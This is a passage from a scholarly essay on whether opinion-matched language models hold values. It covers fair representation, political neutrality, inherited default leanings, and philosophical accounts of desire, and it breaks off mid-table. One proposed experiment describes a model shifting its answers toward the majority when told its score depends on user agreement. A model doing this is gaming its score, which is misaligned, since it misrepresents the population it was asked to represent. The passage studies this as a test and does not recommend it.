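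A ballot-counting machine gives every vote the same weight, but the commitment to political equality belongs to the people who wrote the election law. The same could be true of a system that applies a subtler rule. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated judge, based on a language model, that rates whether AI answers about the news are neutral. Experts wrote the standards and labelled examples, and the developers adjusted the judge until it reproduced the labels, keeping the standards fixed. Where experts disagreed deeply, a larger group decided, by majority vote if necessary. The judge agreed well with the experts' consensus, scoring 0.86 on a measure for which 1 is perfect, but every part of the standard it applied, including the majority vote, came from the experts.

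The model's answers may stay in proportion across groups only because the training data were in proportion. This would explain the constancy without a commitment to fair representation, since the model would have learned many frequencies rather than a rule. The loss used in distribution matching makes this explanation more plausible, because a model could reach an equally low loss by matching a panel with far too many men.

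Matching outputs can't show which of these explanations is correct. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how language models and organisations weigh the evidence in a decision. In one field, it found that models reached similar accuracy even though some weighed the evidence much more like the organisation than others did. Its models were not trained to match opinion distributions, but the same problem applies to models that are.

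### What holding the rule would look like

A model committed to fair representation should represent opinions fairly even where its training data gave it no answer to copy. In the same way, a moderator who cares about fairness asks for the missing speakers when her list leaves out one side.

One way to test this view is to give the model a new kind of task. It could be told that a town splits 70/25/5 on the death penalty and asked to write 20 letters from residents to the local newspaper, with no mention of balance. A model that applies proportional representation would write about 14, 5 and 1 letters for the three groups. This result would be better evidence of a commitment to fair representation than accurate predictions on unfamiliar survey questions, such as Suh and colleagues obtained, because forecasting a frequency is only part of representing people. It would still not be decisive,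 because a simulator that drew each letter-writer from the described town would produce the same mix without any concern for fairness.

A skewed sample would more sharply separate copying a sample from using it to represent a population. Suppose the prompt describes a town with equal numbers of men and women, then gives the results of a poll of 800 men and 200 women. The death penalty has the support of 80% of the men and 40% of the women polled. Overall support is 72% in the raw sample, but 60% when men and women are weighted equally. If the model's own answers settle near 72%, it is copying the sample. If they settle near 60% without any instruction to correct the figures, it is using the sample to represent the town. Correcting the figures on request would show only that the model is capable of doing so.

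A model committed to fair representation should also keep to it when another policy would score better. An experimenter could test this by asking the model to speak for the town that splits 70/25/5, while telling it that its score depends on how many users agree with it. Always giving the majority answer wins 70% agreement, against 55.5% for answering in proportion. If the model's answers drifted towards "keep", the score evidently influenced them more than the proportions did. The prompt would have to keep the town as the population to represent, because the model might otherwise treat a remark about the user's own views as naming a new group. It would also be evidence of the commitment if the model detected that an instruction would misrepresent a group, for instance by presenting the 5% as the majority.

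Chat models may apply some standard of fair coverage without being told to, though the evidence is weak. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, the researchers removed their definition of neutrality from the prompt and had the models rate 200 of the articles again. The models gave exactly the same rating 86% of the time, and only about 4% of ratings switched between positive and negative. But several of the definition's eight parts concern tone or the line between fact and opinion, so the ratings could have stayed the same because the models recognise loaded language, even if they have no standard for how much coverage each view should get. The models tested were also not trained to match human opinion distributions.

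### Whether the commitment stays second-order

Even if a model holds the rule, a critic can object that the rule is really a first-order value. The objection is clearest when someone decides that a view is too harmful to repeat. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) gives apology for Nazism as an example of what a model would have to accommodate if it gave every opinion an equal chance. Nearly everyone will want to exclude some views, and doing so requires a judgement of harm.

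Such a judgement also changes the model's answers to the disputed question. If the developer removes the 5% who want mandatory executions, the remaining shares must again total 100%, so "keep" rises from 70% to about 74% of answers and "abolish" from 25% to about 26%. The model now answers differently about the death penalty because the developer evaluated one of the views on it. A defender can avoid this only by excluding no views, even cruel ones.

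Counting people equally is also a moral position. Suppose a survey asks whether convicted murderers' opinions about the death penalty should count, and 30% of respondents say no. A model that answers in proportion will say no about 30% of the time. But if its target distribution weights all respondents equally, including convicted murderers, the weighting already follows the view of the other 70%.

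Choosing at random doesn't settle what counts as fair representation. Phillips-Brown (2024), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws a name at random, a Democrat gets the interview with probability 2/6. If it draws a party first and then a name, that probability is 1/2, and each Democrat has a 1/4 chance while each Republican has 1/8. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. Similarly, if a model draws a person at random, the three views on the death penalty come up 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, but if it draws a view, each comes up a third of the time. Choosing between these methods requires deciding whether people or positions should have equal chances.

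These points show that a second-order commitment has moral content, but not that it amounts to an opinion about the death penalty. Whether a value is first-order depends on the question at issue. "Every adult's view counts equally" is a first-order position on political equality, but it favours neither side on the death penalty. The answers it yields would follow the population's views, so they would be mostly abolitionist in an abolitionist country. "Only second-order commitments" is therefore too strong if it means that the model has no substantive values, though the model may still have none on the question the user asked. Excluding harmful views is the harder case, because the judgement that a view is harmful can be about that same question.

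Political liberalism, the tradition that Rawls's work shaped, offers a fuller defence. Its central idea here is neutrality of justification, which means that the reasons for a political principle should not depend on one way of life being better than another. Someone who thinks murderers deserve death and someone who thinks the state must never kill could both accept a rule of equal representation without either admitting that the other was right. Fisher and colleagues grant that this kind of neutrality may be possible, provided one accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance.

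The defence supports having some fair procedure more than it supports answering in proportion. Stray and colleagues appeal to Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose principles without knowing their own position in society. They apply it to equal approval, which also maximises the approval of the least satisfied side. Someone who might belong to the 5% has an obvious reason to prefer equal approval to hearing her view in one answer out of 20. A developer can offer a good justification for choosing the rule, but that doesn't show that the model holds it.

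### The dispute over political neutrality

Whether an AI system can be politically neutral became a practical question in July 2025, when the White House required AI for government contractors to be "ideologically neutral". Fisher and colleagues had already argued that it can't be. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They say the idea of neutrality itself favours some views, because it includes a commitment to tolerance and civility. Choosing a midpoint between left and right isn't neutral either, because moderate opinions are political positions too, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is stronger. They also argue that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, since its effects are uncertain and its designers' intentions are hidden.

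A model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular instance. For most models this would be a sampling flaw, but a distribution-matched model is designed to work this way.

Fisher and colleagues recommend approximations to neutrality, such as refusing to answer, labelling a response as biased, or having many AI systems with different leanings. A distribution-matched model resembles the last of these, but within a single system. People who choose among several systems can learn which way each one leans, but a user who gets a single sampled answer from a distribution-matched model doesn't know the leaning behind it.

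Stray accepts that AI systems "can't and shouldn't be value-free", so he defines neutrality by how a system handles competing demands from people with different values. He also thinks a neutral system can change users' opinions. A model trained never to shift anyone's vote would have to hide good arguments, because good arguments change minds. The 2026 experiment gives his position some support, since each of the 20 issues had a response that both sides rated above 0.60. But conservatives rated the balanced response to the abortion question 26 points lower than a response that took their side, and one participant wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

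*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* suggests that neutrality may be unreachable. It recommends that developers instead document the political make-up of their training data, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its source.

Much of this disagreement is about how strictly to define "neutral". Phillips-Brown calls a system neutral only if values outside its aim play no part in what it does. Most aims are too vague to meet that standard. "Represent people fairly", for example, doesn't settle whether people or positions should be equal, so a developer needs some further value to choose between proportional and equal space. That choice completes the aim, whereas quietly adding ten points to the abolitionist share would override it. The second-order view needs only a weaker neutrality, which lets other values complete the aim but not override it. On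 this view, the model has a value, but that value doesn't tilt its answer on the death penalty.

Critics of formal equality would say that even an impartial rule can favor one side, because treating unequal groups by the same standard preserves the inequality between them. Stray and colleagues reply that maximum equal approval gives a small group more weight than its size alone would, which works against one common form of power. Defenders of proportional answering can't make this reply, since their rule gives a group with 5% of the population exactly 5% of the answers.

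## The view that it conceals default values

On this view, a model trained to match human opinion distributions conceals default values, though it need not do so deliberately. The network already leaned towards some positions before it was trained on survey results. That training taught it to reproduce human frequencies on certain questions and for certain groups, but the earlier leaning returns wherever the target is weak or missing. This could happen on a topic that no pollster has covered, for a group with few respondents, or when a prompt names no population.

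The training method makes it plausible that the model still has default values. SubPOP's low-rank adaptation only adds weights, so deleting them would restore the original model along with any leanings it had. The effect of training also varies by subject. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found that opinion-trained models generalized to new questions in the same domain, but that their success on other topics depended on how those topics were related to the training ones.

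If a model has a hidden default, its errors should mostly be in the same direction, but the average distances reported for SubPOP can't show direction.

### Pretraining text and assistant training

A leaning could come from the pretraining text, which over-represents the people who write most online. It could also come from assistant training, in which developers write guidelines and paid raters judge the model's answers.

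Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison of the two in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They put 1,498 Pew questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs without naming a population, and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance as a share of the largest possible distance, so 1 is a perfect match. These are the scores for two OpenAI models, the pretrained davinci and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained further on human feedback.

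| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The pretrained model came closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while the feedback-trained model came closest to liberals and people with high incomes. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were also closer to well-educated people, but AI21's behaved much like the pretrained models. So assistant training can change a model's leaning, but doesn't always.

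The table also shows that text-davinci-003 matched every group, including liberals, worse than davinci did. It typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, such as approving of Joe Biden, whereas even people who share a political label disagree with each other. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common liberal and moderate views, but not the range of views within those groups.

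Loss of variety in a model's answers is a separate effect from a political leaning, and is not evidence of one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss after assistant training comes from models dropping unhelpful content and putting several views into one longer response. Their explanation concerns open-ended answers, but a model that must answer a multiple-choice question with one letter cannot give several views.

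The 2023 result most relevant to the claim about hidden defaults comes from prompts that named a group. Naming one usually brought the answers somewhat closer to that group's, but the models still matched some groups better than others, as one would expect if a default persisted despite the prompt. The default varied by topic, however, since even text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues deny that the models have opinions of their own and say the models reflect the people involved in their design. They point out that the groups OpenAI's models matched best resembled the published demographics of its raters, but add that the data behind its commercial systems aren't public.

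In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave a psychological questionnaire to the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B and to the assistant that Meta built from it. The questionnaire measures whether someone sees the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. The human norms came from 5,171 adults. The pretrained model was within the human range on three of the scales and just below it on "enticing". The assistant scored significantly lower on "good", "safe" and "alive". Eight chat models from six laboratories had averages below the human mean on all four scales, and telling them they were philosophers or AI agents made no difference to the scores.

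These are beliefs about the world rather than positions on policy, but the comparison is still good evidence that assistant training can add a leaning that the pretrained weights lacked. A developer who builds a distribution-matched model from pretrained weights, as Suh and colleagues mainly did, would not inherit that leaning.

### Chat models in 2026

In the study that tested balanced responses, Stray and colleagues also collected ordinary responses from five chat models, with minimal prompting. Participants rated these on the same scale from 0 to 1.

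| Model | Approval from the liberal side | Approval from the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The gaps probably come from what the default responses said, rather than from liberals liking AI answers more in general, because the two sides gave almost equal approval to the deliberately balanced responses. The direction varied by issue. Most of the models pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and on constitutional protection for hate speech. Grok's average gap was near zero, but it leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation.

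*PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight chat models during extended role play, on a scale from −100 for the most conservative ideals to +100 for the most liberal. Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its scores varied far more between scenarios than the other models' did. No model moved by more than 8.5 points between the first and last stages, so these leanings were fairly stable over a conversation.

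The pattern also appears in models from developers outside the US. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used a questionnaire on moral foundations and the World Values Survey to compare ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. It concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models. One possible explanation is that the models were trained on overlapping text.

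Measured leanings can also depend on the form of the question. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had open instruction-tuned models simulate adults in Chile, France and Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the models' choices. In another experiment, the prompt gave each respondent's political position as a number on a left–right scale. The researchers measured how far each proposal divided the left from the right, and compared Qwen3-32B's pattern with the human one. In Chile, the correlation was −0.44 when the prompt gave only the number, so the simulated political divisions were roughly the reverse of the real ones. The correlation rose to +0.41 when the researchers labelled the ends of the scale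 as extreme left and extreme right.

The leaning that Stray and colleagues found is harder to attribute to accidents of wording, because it appears across 200 prompts taken from real Reddit posts. However, all of these results come from chat models. They show what a distribution-matched model might inherit if its developer started from a chat model, but they are weaker evidence about a model built on pretrained weights.

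### Spectrum Tuning and strong priors

Whether training can override an inherited leaning depends partly on how strong the leaning is. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models adapt to a distribution they must learn from the prompt. A prompt might contain several of one person's survey answers, and the model would have to predict that person's next answer.

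Spectrum Suite is a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Much of it records how people differ, such as in their survey opinions or in which chatbot replies they prefer. In other tasks, the model has to draw from a numerical distribution or produce one of many equally good texts, such as a poem in a given form. The researchers used the collection to compare pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

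Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train assistants for. As a check, the team ran the same experiment on eight ordinary tests of ability, where instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The instruction-tuned models could therefore still use examples in a prompt, but had more trouble when the examples required an unfamiliar distribution.

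Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create "very strong priors" that examples in the prompt can't easily override. A prior here is what the model would predict without the examples. They also suggest that developers may have trained models too much on tasks with a single right answer, or fitted them too closely to particular benchmarks. They leave the choice between these explanations to later work.

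The hypothesis fits the idea of hidden defaults, but a prior can be strong without favouring a political side. In one task, predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the instruction-tuned Gemma was only slightly less accurate than the pretrained one (40.4% against 42.1%), but the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.015 to 0.223. Most of the decline in performance was overconfidence, and an overconfident model can be wrong in either direction.

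To fix this, Sorensen and colleagues trained the pretrained models for one pass on about 38,800 sequences from Spectrum Suite, a method they call Spectrum Tuning. Each sequence contains many examples in random order, usually after a description of the task. The loss counts only the outputs, such as a respondent's answers to questions. The model has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by giving each plausible answer the right probability. For each later output, it can also use the earlier examples, and its loss is lowest when it revises its prediction by the right amount. A fifth of the sequences have no description, so the model must rely on the examples.

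The models were tested on seven datasets kept out of training, most of them about human responses. The measure was Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of KL divergence that is always finite and is 0 for a perfect match. The average across models and datasets was 0.228 for the instruction-tuned models, 0.083 for the pretrained ones and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Spectrum Tuning did better than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 cases, about equally well in 10 and worse in one.

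Starting from pretrained weights therefore avoids most of the mismatch, but it may not be essential. Applying Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned weights instead gave the same average divergence, 0.069. Those models adapted slightly less well to examples in the prompt, with a loss 8% higher on multiple-choice tasks and about 5% higher on free text. In the SubPOP experiments, a chat model nearly caught up on one survey after fine-tuning but remained behind on another.

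This is evidence against the idea that training cannot change a chat model's defaults, but a default could still survive in weaker form. Finding one would require measuring the direction of the model's errors.

### Mirrored targets

A simple formula shows how such a test could work. It is an illustration, and no experiment has established that real models behave this way. Suppose that a model's probability of answering "support" is a weighted average of the target and a default:

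output = (1 − w) × target + w × default.

The weight w is the share of the answer that comes from the default. On a familiar question about a well-surveyed group, w might be close to 0. It would be 1 if the prompt specifies no population and the training data contain nothing relevant. If the hidden-defaults view is right, w should rise as the prompt and training data do less to specify the target.

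In one example, w = 0.2, and support for a policy is 30% in one town and 70% in another. The two targets are mirror images of each other.

| Default | Target | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | +0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.04 |

Both errors favour "support" if the default is 0.80, but they are equal and opposite if it is 0.50, which amounts to uncertainty between two options. One target would not have been enough to tell these defaults apart, because an error of +0.04 at a target of 0.30 could come from a default of 0.50 with a weight of 0.2 or a default of 0.80 with a weight of 0.08.

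The error is w × (default − target). If the two targets are t and 1 − t, the errors add up to w × (2 × default − 1), which is zero only when w is zero or the default is 0.50. Subtracting the second error from the first leaves w × (1 − 2t). In the first two rows of the table, this difference is 0.08 and 1 − 2t is 0.4, so w is 0.2. The default is the target plus the error divided by w, which is 0.30 + 0.10/0.2 = 0.80. An experimenter who knew only the targets and the outputs could therefore work out both w and the default, provided that w was the same for both towns.

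The method also identifies overconfidence, the main fault of instruction-tuned models on the World Values Survey task. Suppose a model exaggerates every majority, turning 30% into 20% and 70% into 80%. Its errors of −0.10 and +0.10 add up to zero, so there is no leaning. The calculated w is −0.5, which indicates that the model is moving away from an even split rather than towards a default.

An experimenter who counts answers needs many of them. The errors in the first two rows add up to 0.12, but with 100 answers per town, chance alone would give that sum a standard deviation of about 0.07. With 1,000 answers per town, the standard deviation falls to about 0.02. The experimenter also needs to vary the order of the options. In the experiments by Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, the Gemma and Qwen models tended to choose whichever proposal came first, and the Ministral models tended to choose the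 second. If "support" always came first, a model's tendency to choose the first option could be mistaken for support for the policy.

### A guess about people

Even a consistent pull towards "support" may have no preference behind it. The model may just be making a guess about what people think.

Imagine a researcher who has to estimate support for a policy in an unfamiliar town. She polls 20 residents, of whom 6 support it. She also knows that 80% of people nationwide do, and she gives this the weight of 5 extra respondents. Her estimate is

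(6 + 0.8 × 5) / (20 + 5) = 0.40.

If 14 of the 20 had supported the policy, the estimate would have been 0.72. The two estimates match the outputs in the first two rows of the table, with w equal to 5/25, or 0.2. The researcher's estimates lean towards "support" because she believes most people support the policy, though she may detest it herself. Combining a small sample with wider knowledge in this way is good statistical practice.

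A language model knows a lot about how different groups answer survey questions. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked chat models and crowd workers to estimate how various groups had answered such questions. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual shares for each answer. GPT-4's average error was 0.204, and the crowd workers' was 0.250. So when a prompt gives little information about a population, the model can still make a reasonable guess.

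The guess can also be badly wrong without expressing a preference. Meister and colleagues had models predict how likely Democrats and Republicans were to read particular books. The models overestimated Democrats' interest, with "very unlikely" making up only 13% of the simulated answers, against 33% of the real ones. The gap shrank considerably when the prompt included the group's real answers on five similar books. A mistaken belief about Democrats explains both results better than a wish that they would read more.

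This suggests one way to tell a guess from a preference. A guess should matter less as evidence about the population accumulates, while a preference has no comparable reason to fade. If the researcher polls 200 people and 60 support the policy, her estimate is 64/205, or 0.31. That is close to the poll's own figure of 0.30, so the national figure barely affects it. Guesses and preferences are harder to separate in a pretrained model because it may have learned both from the same text. If most of the writers favoured a policy, the model could have learned from them both to expect support for it and to express that support.

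### When the prompt gives the exact frequencies

In the cleanest version of this test, the prompt would give the model the real distribution of opinion so that it didn't have to guess. One prompt could say that a complete count of a town's adults found 30% in favour of a policy, then instruct the model to answer as a resident picked at random. A second prompt would put the figure at 70%. If the pull towards "support" vanished, it probably came from a guess about the town's opinions. Such a guess would no longer be an obvious explanation if the pull remained.

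But even if the trained model still leaned toward certain answers, that would not have to be a preference, because a model can know a distribution and still fail to sample from it. Meister and colleagues showed this with a biased coin, where a preference for one side is not a plausible explanation. They gave a language model the exact probability of heads in the prompt and told it to simulate one flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the stated ones. The results were much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or reported the probability in words.

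The same gap appears with opinions. GPT-4's average error was 0.229 when it stated a group's percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.550 when Meister and colleagues read the probabilities of its next answer directly. Guessing every option equally often would have given an error of 0.363. Across the five chat models, the error was 9% to 44% higher for writing a sequence than for stating the percentages. Part of that increase is unavoidable, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

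*Speak vs. Know* found a similar split in newer models. Three instruction-tuned models had to represent a particular country on the World Values Survey. On 37% of questions, the answer to which they assigned the highest percentage differed from the one they were most likely to give. The two top answers were about equally close to the most common human answer, which weakens the case for treating the stated percentages as the model's knowledge and its actual answers as its hidden opinion. The two mainly differed in spread. The models' own answers were much more concentrated than human opinion, while their stated percentages were slightly too even.

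The gap between the distribution a model states and the one it produces when sampled does not always run in the same direction. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge whether posts were offensive or abusive, and found that repeated sampling matched human disagreement better than asking for percentages. They also warn that variety in a model's answers may reflect uncertainty as much as opinion. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were better at stating a distribution than at sampling from it, while models trained on human behaviour tended to be better at sampling. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at sampling and last at stating the distribution.

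That reversal matters here because distribution-matched models also learn from human responses. They may be less prone to the coin-flip problem than the chat models that Meister and colleagues tested, and any remaining pull would then be more informative. An experimenter would have to check this for each model, perhaps by repeating the test with a coin in place of the policy and keeping the percentages, the answer letters and their order the same. If the policy questions gave errors of +0.10 and +0.02 and the coin gave +0.04 and −0.04, the consistent pull would have something to do with the policy. If the coin errors were also +0.10 and +0.02, the pull would come from the answer format.

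A guess about public opinion could also influence the model's answers when the prompt gives a figure for the town. A reader told that only 30% of a town supports a policy that is popular everywhere else might reasonably suspect a misprint, and the model might likewise give the stated figure less than full weight. To distinguish the model's guess from its default, the experimenter could choose a policy on which the two differ. Suppose the model estimates that 70% of the public supports the policy, but answers "support" only 20% of the time when the prompt names no population. If the prompt then describes a town that splits evenly and w is 0.2, a pull towards the guess would raise the model's answers to 54%, while a pull towards the default would lower them to 44%. A result of 44% would be hard to explain as a belief about other people, as long as the model's stated estimate accurately reflected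 its guess. That assumption would need testing for a model like Centaur, which samples distributions far better than it states them.

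## What would make a value the model's own

Suppose the test comes out at 44%, so that a distribution-matched model leans against a policy in a way that no belief about the public explains. People could still disagree about whether the lean is a sampling fault or a real opinion. More measurements might not settle this, because the disagreement is partly about what having an opinion involves.

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem for desires. A value is more than a passing wish, but someone who values the abolition of the death penalty at least wants it abolished, so a theory of desire gives minimum conditions for having a value.

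### Dispositions to act

Dispositionalists hold that wanting something means being disposed to behave in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to want P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. This definition doesn't require feelings or any particular internal mechanism.

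Stalnaker's definition of desire requires behaviour that promotes the thing desired. Printing the letter for "support" doesn't bring any policy closer, so a model that only ever prints answer letters has no desire about the death penalty on this definition, even if it prints "support" every time. Its letters do produce a match with the population, but to count as wanting that match, the model would have to act on information about it. A coin weighted to land heads 60% of the time matches a 60/40 population, but it still lands heads 60% of the time after opinion shifts to 45/55. A model that learned of the shift from its prompt and moved its answers to 45/55 would be behaving as if it wanted to match.

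If a model writes 60 letters to legislators in favour of a policy and 40 against, the net effect is to promote the policy, but that isn't much like a desire for it. Similarly, few people would consider someone an abolitionist who gave money to an abolition campaign in three months out of five and to its opponents in the other two.

The definition is also easy to satisfy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on such accounts a simple program trained by reinforcement learning could have beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system with only the right behaviour is at best a borderline believer. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues write that language models want nothing because they aren't sentient, and have only tendencies similar to preferences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that most theories of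 desire don't require consciousness, and that one can imagine an agent who acts from duty and takes no pleasure in it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives some reason to credit language models with beliefs and desires, though further evidence could overturn it, and that crediting them with consciousness calls for more caution.

### The best explanation of the behaviour

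Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such explanations by whether they are accurate, whether they predict behaviour in many different circumstances, and how easily one can derive the predictions. An apple's desire to reach the ground is a bad explanation of its fall, because we can't tell when the apple has the desire except by seeing it fall. A friend's desire for coffee explains more than her buying a cup, since it also predicts that she won't want more after drinking a lot and may want some tomorrow.

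A model might match the opinions of four groups in which support for a policy is 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Someone who thinks the model favours the policy, and so predicts "support" every time, will be right half the time. Someone who looks up each group's majority answer in the survey will be right 70% of the time, with no more effort.

Lederman and Mahowald's case for crediting language models with beliefs depends on the lack of an easy alternative way to predict their behaviour. If a user says that Lu is a professor of French history, a model may add that Lu teaches students and reads French. Explaining this through billions of weights would be correct but useless for prediction, while "the model believes that Lu is a French history professor" predicts it well. When a model trained to match opinion distributions answers a surveyed question, the survey results are an easy alternative. Lederman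 and Mahowald similarly dismiss the beliefs of ELIZA, an early chatbot, because treating it as a lookup table better predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes. But no survey table predicts what a model will write in an essay. The hypothesis that the model favours a policy, or tries to represent people fairly, might predict that better.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, see instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. By instability they mean that chatbots behave differently after a small change of wording. A distribution-matched model is a harder case because it is designed to give different answers to the same prompt.

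There are two ways to explain how a model with such varied outputs could have goals of its own. One is that every session produces a separate agent, so that a model playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry it wrote the day before. If people split 60 to 40 in favor of a policy, 100 conversations with a distribution-matched model would then produce about 60 agents who support it and 40 who oppose it. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the outputs, and that the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. In a distribution-matched model, that goal might be to keep its answers in proportion to human opinion, as the second-order view holds. It might also be a first-order preference that the answers mostly hide.

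Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They are impressed by AI agents that plan, write and debug software, but note that users set the agents' goals and that each session starts without memory of the last. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that alignment training produces shallow tendencies that shift with the prompt.

### Internal states that drive action

On representational accounts, a desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and has the right effects on behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent things. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A separate classifier then predicted from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate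 of 1.7%.

A model trained to match opinion distributions may have a state that represents how many Southerners support a policy. Training would have favoured such a state, and on some theories being selected in this way is part of what makes a state a representation. But representing how many people support a policy is closer to believing something about those people than to wanting the policy.

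An intervention could help to distinguish a belief about public opinion from a desire for a policy. Suppose researchers found an internal state linked to the policy and amplified that state. If the model's answers rose from 60% to 80% support, and its stated estimate of public support also rose to 80%, the state would be working like a belief about the public. If the model's letters and advice became more favourable to the policy while its estimate stayed at 60%, the state would be working more like a desire.

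Goldstein and Levinstein expect researchers to make faster progress on representational accounts than on interpretationism, because they can inspect every part of a network. They caution that on representational accounts too, a state that doesn't guide behaviour consistently across prompts may not count as a belief, however much information it carries.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more confident, but mainly about language agents, which are programs that surround a language model with files of memories, goals and plans. In the simulated town of Smallville, one agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited all the residents and asked what activities they would like. The sentence that records the goal has a meaning and helps cause the behaviour, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it meets the representational standard. They find it unclear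 whether a language model outside such a program has desires stable enough to make it an agent, and SubPOP's models run without files of memories, goals or plans.

### The network, the assistant and the respondent

If there is a desire, it must belong to something. It could belong to the network, whose weights are the same in every conversation, to the assistant character, which Marks and colleagues think can sensibly be said to have goals, or to the respondent the model simulates in one conversation. A pretrained model that is trained directly on survey answers may never have acquired an assistant character, which leaves the network and the respondent.

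Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for something close to the respondent. He thinks users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He says this entity has "quasi-desires", a term that leaves open whether they are real desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks it is unproductive to ask where the entity physically exists.

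Jonathan Birch argues on physical grounds that no character lasts through a conversation, because a data centre in Vancouver may process one step and another in Virginia the next. Only the transcript carries over, and he compares this to a doctor who takes over a patient and receives the previous doctor's notes, but doesn't become that doctor. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two copies of a model are exact functional duplicates, unlike two doctors. They also think Birch looks for the character in the wrong place, because it exists in the exchange between user and model, as a pattern that makes the conversation much easier to predict. They consider this view plausible if one accepts interpretationism, which they don't try to prove.

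Keeling and Street use an example of human role play to show how a character can fail to have a mind. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. One can predict a lot from what the Queen wants, but Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind, because the two players' minds explain the game more simply. They don't think the same argument shows that characters in conversations with language models lack minds. But if a distribution-matched network had its own aim of matching a population and worked out what each simulated respondent should say, the network would look rather like Roberta and the respondents like the Queen.

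Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach a similar conclusion about a marionette. However complex its behaviour, it has no desires, because the explanation for everything it does depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about what it does. So if a network has an aim of its own, the respondents it simulates might have none. The argument doesn't apply to them if the network has no mental states.

### Two questions with 60% support

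A pair of questions can help show whether a model simulates people. Suppose 60% of a population support abolishing the death penalty and 60% support shorter prison sentences. The table shows how common each combination of answers would be if the model drew the two answers independently, and how common it would be in a population where people who hold one view tend to hold the other.

| Pair of answers | Independent draws | Linked views |
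|---|---|---|
| Support both | 36% | 55% |
| Support abolition only | 24% | 5% |
| Support shorter sentences only | 24% | 5% |
| Oppose both | 16% | 35% |

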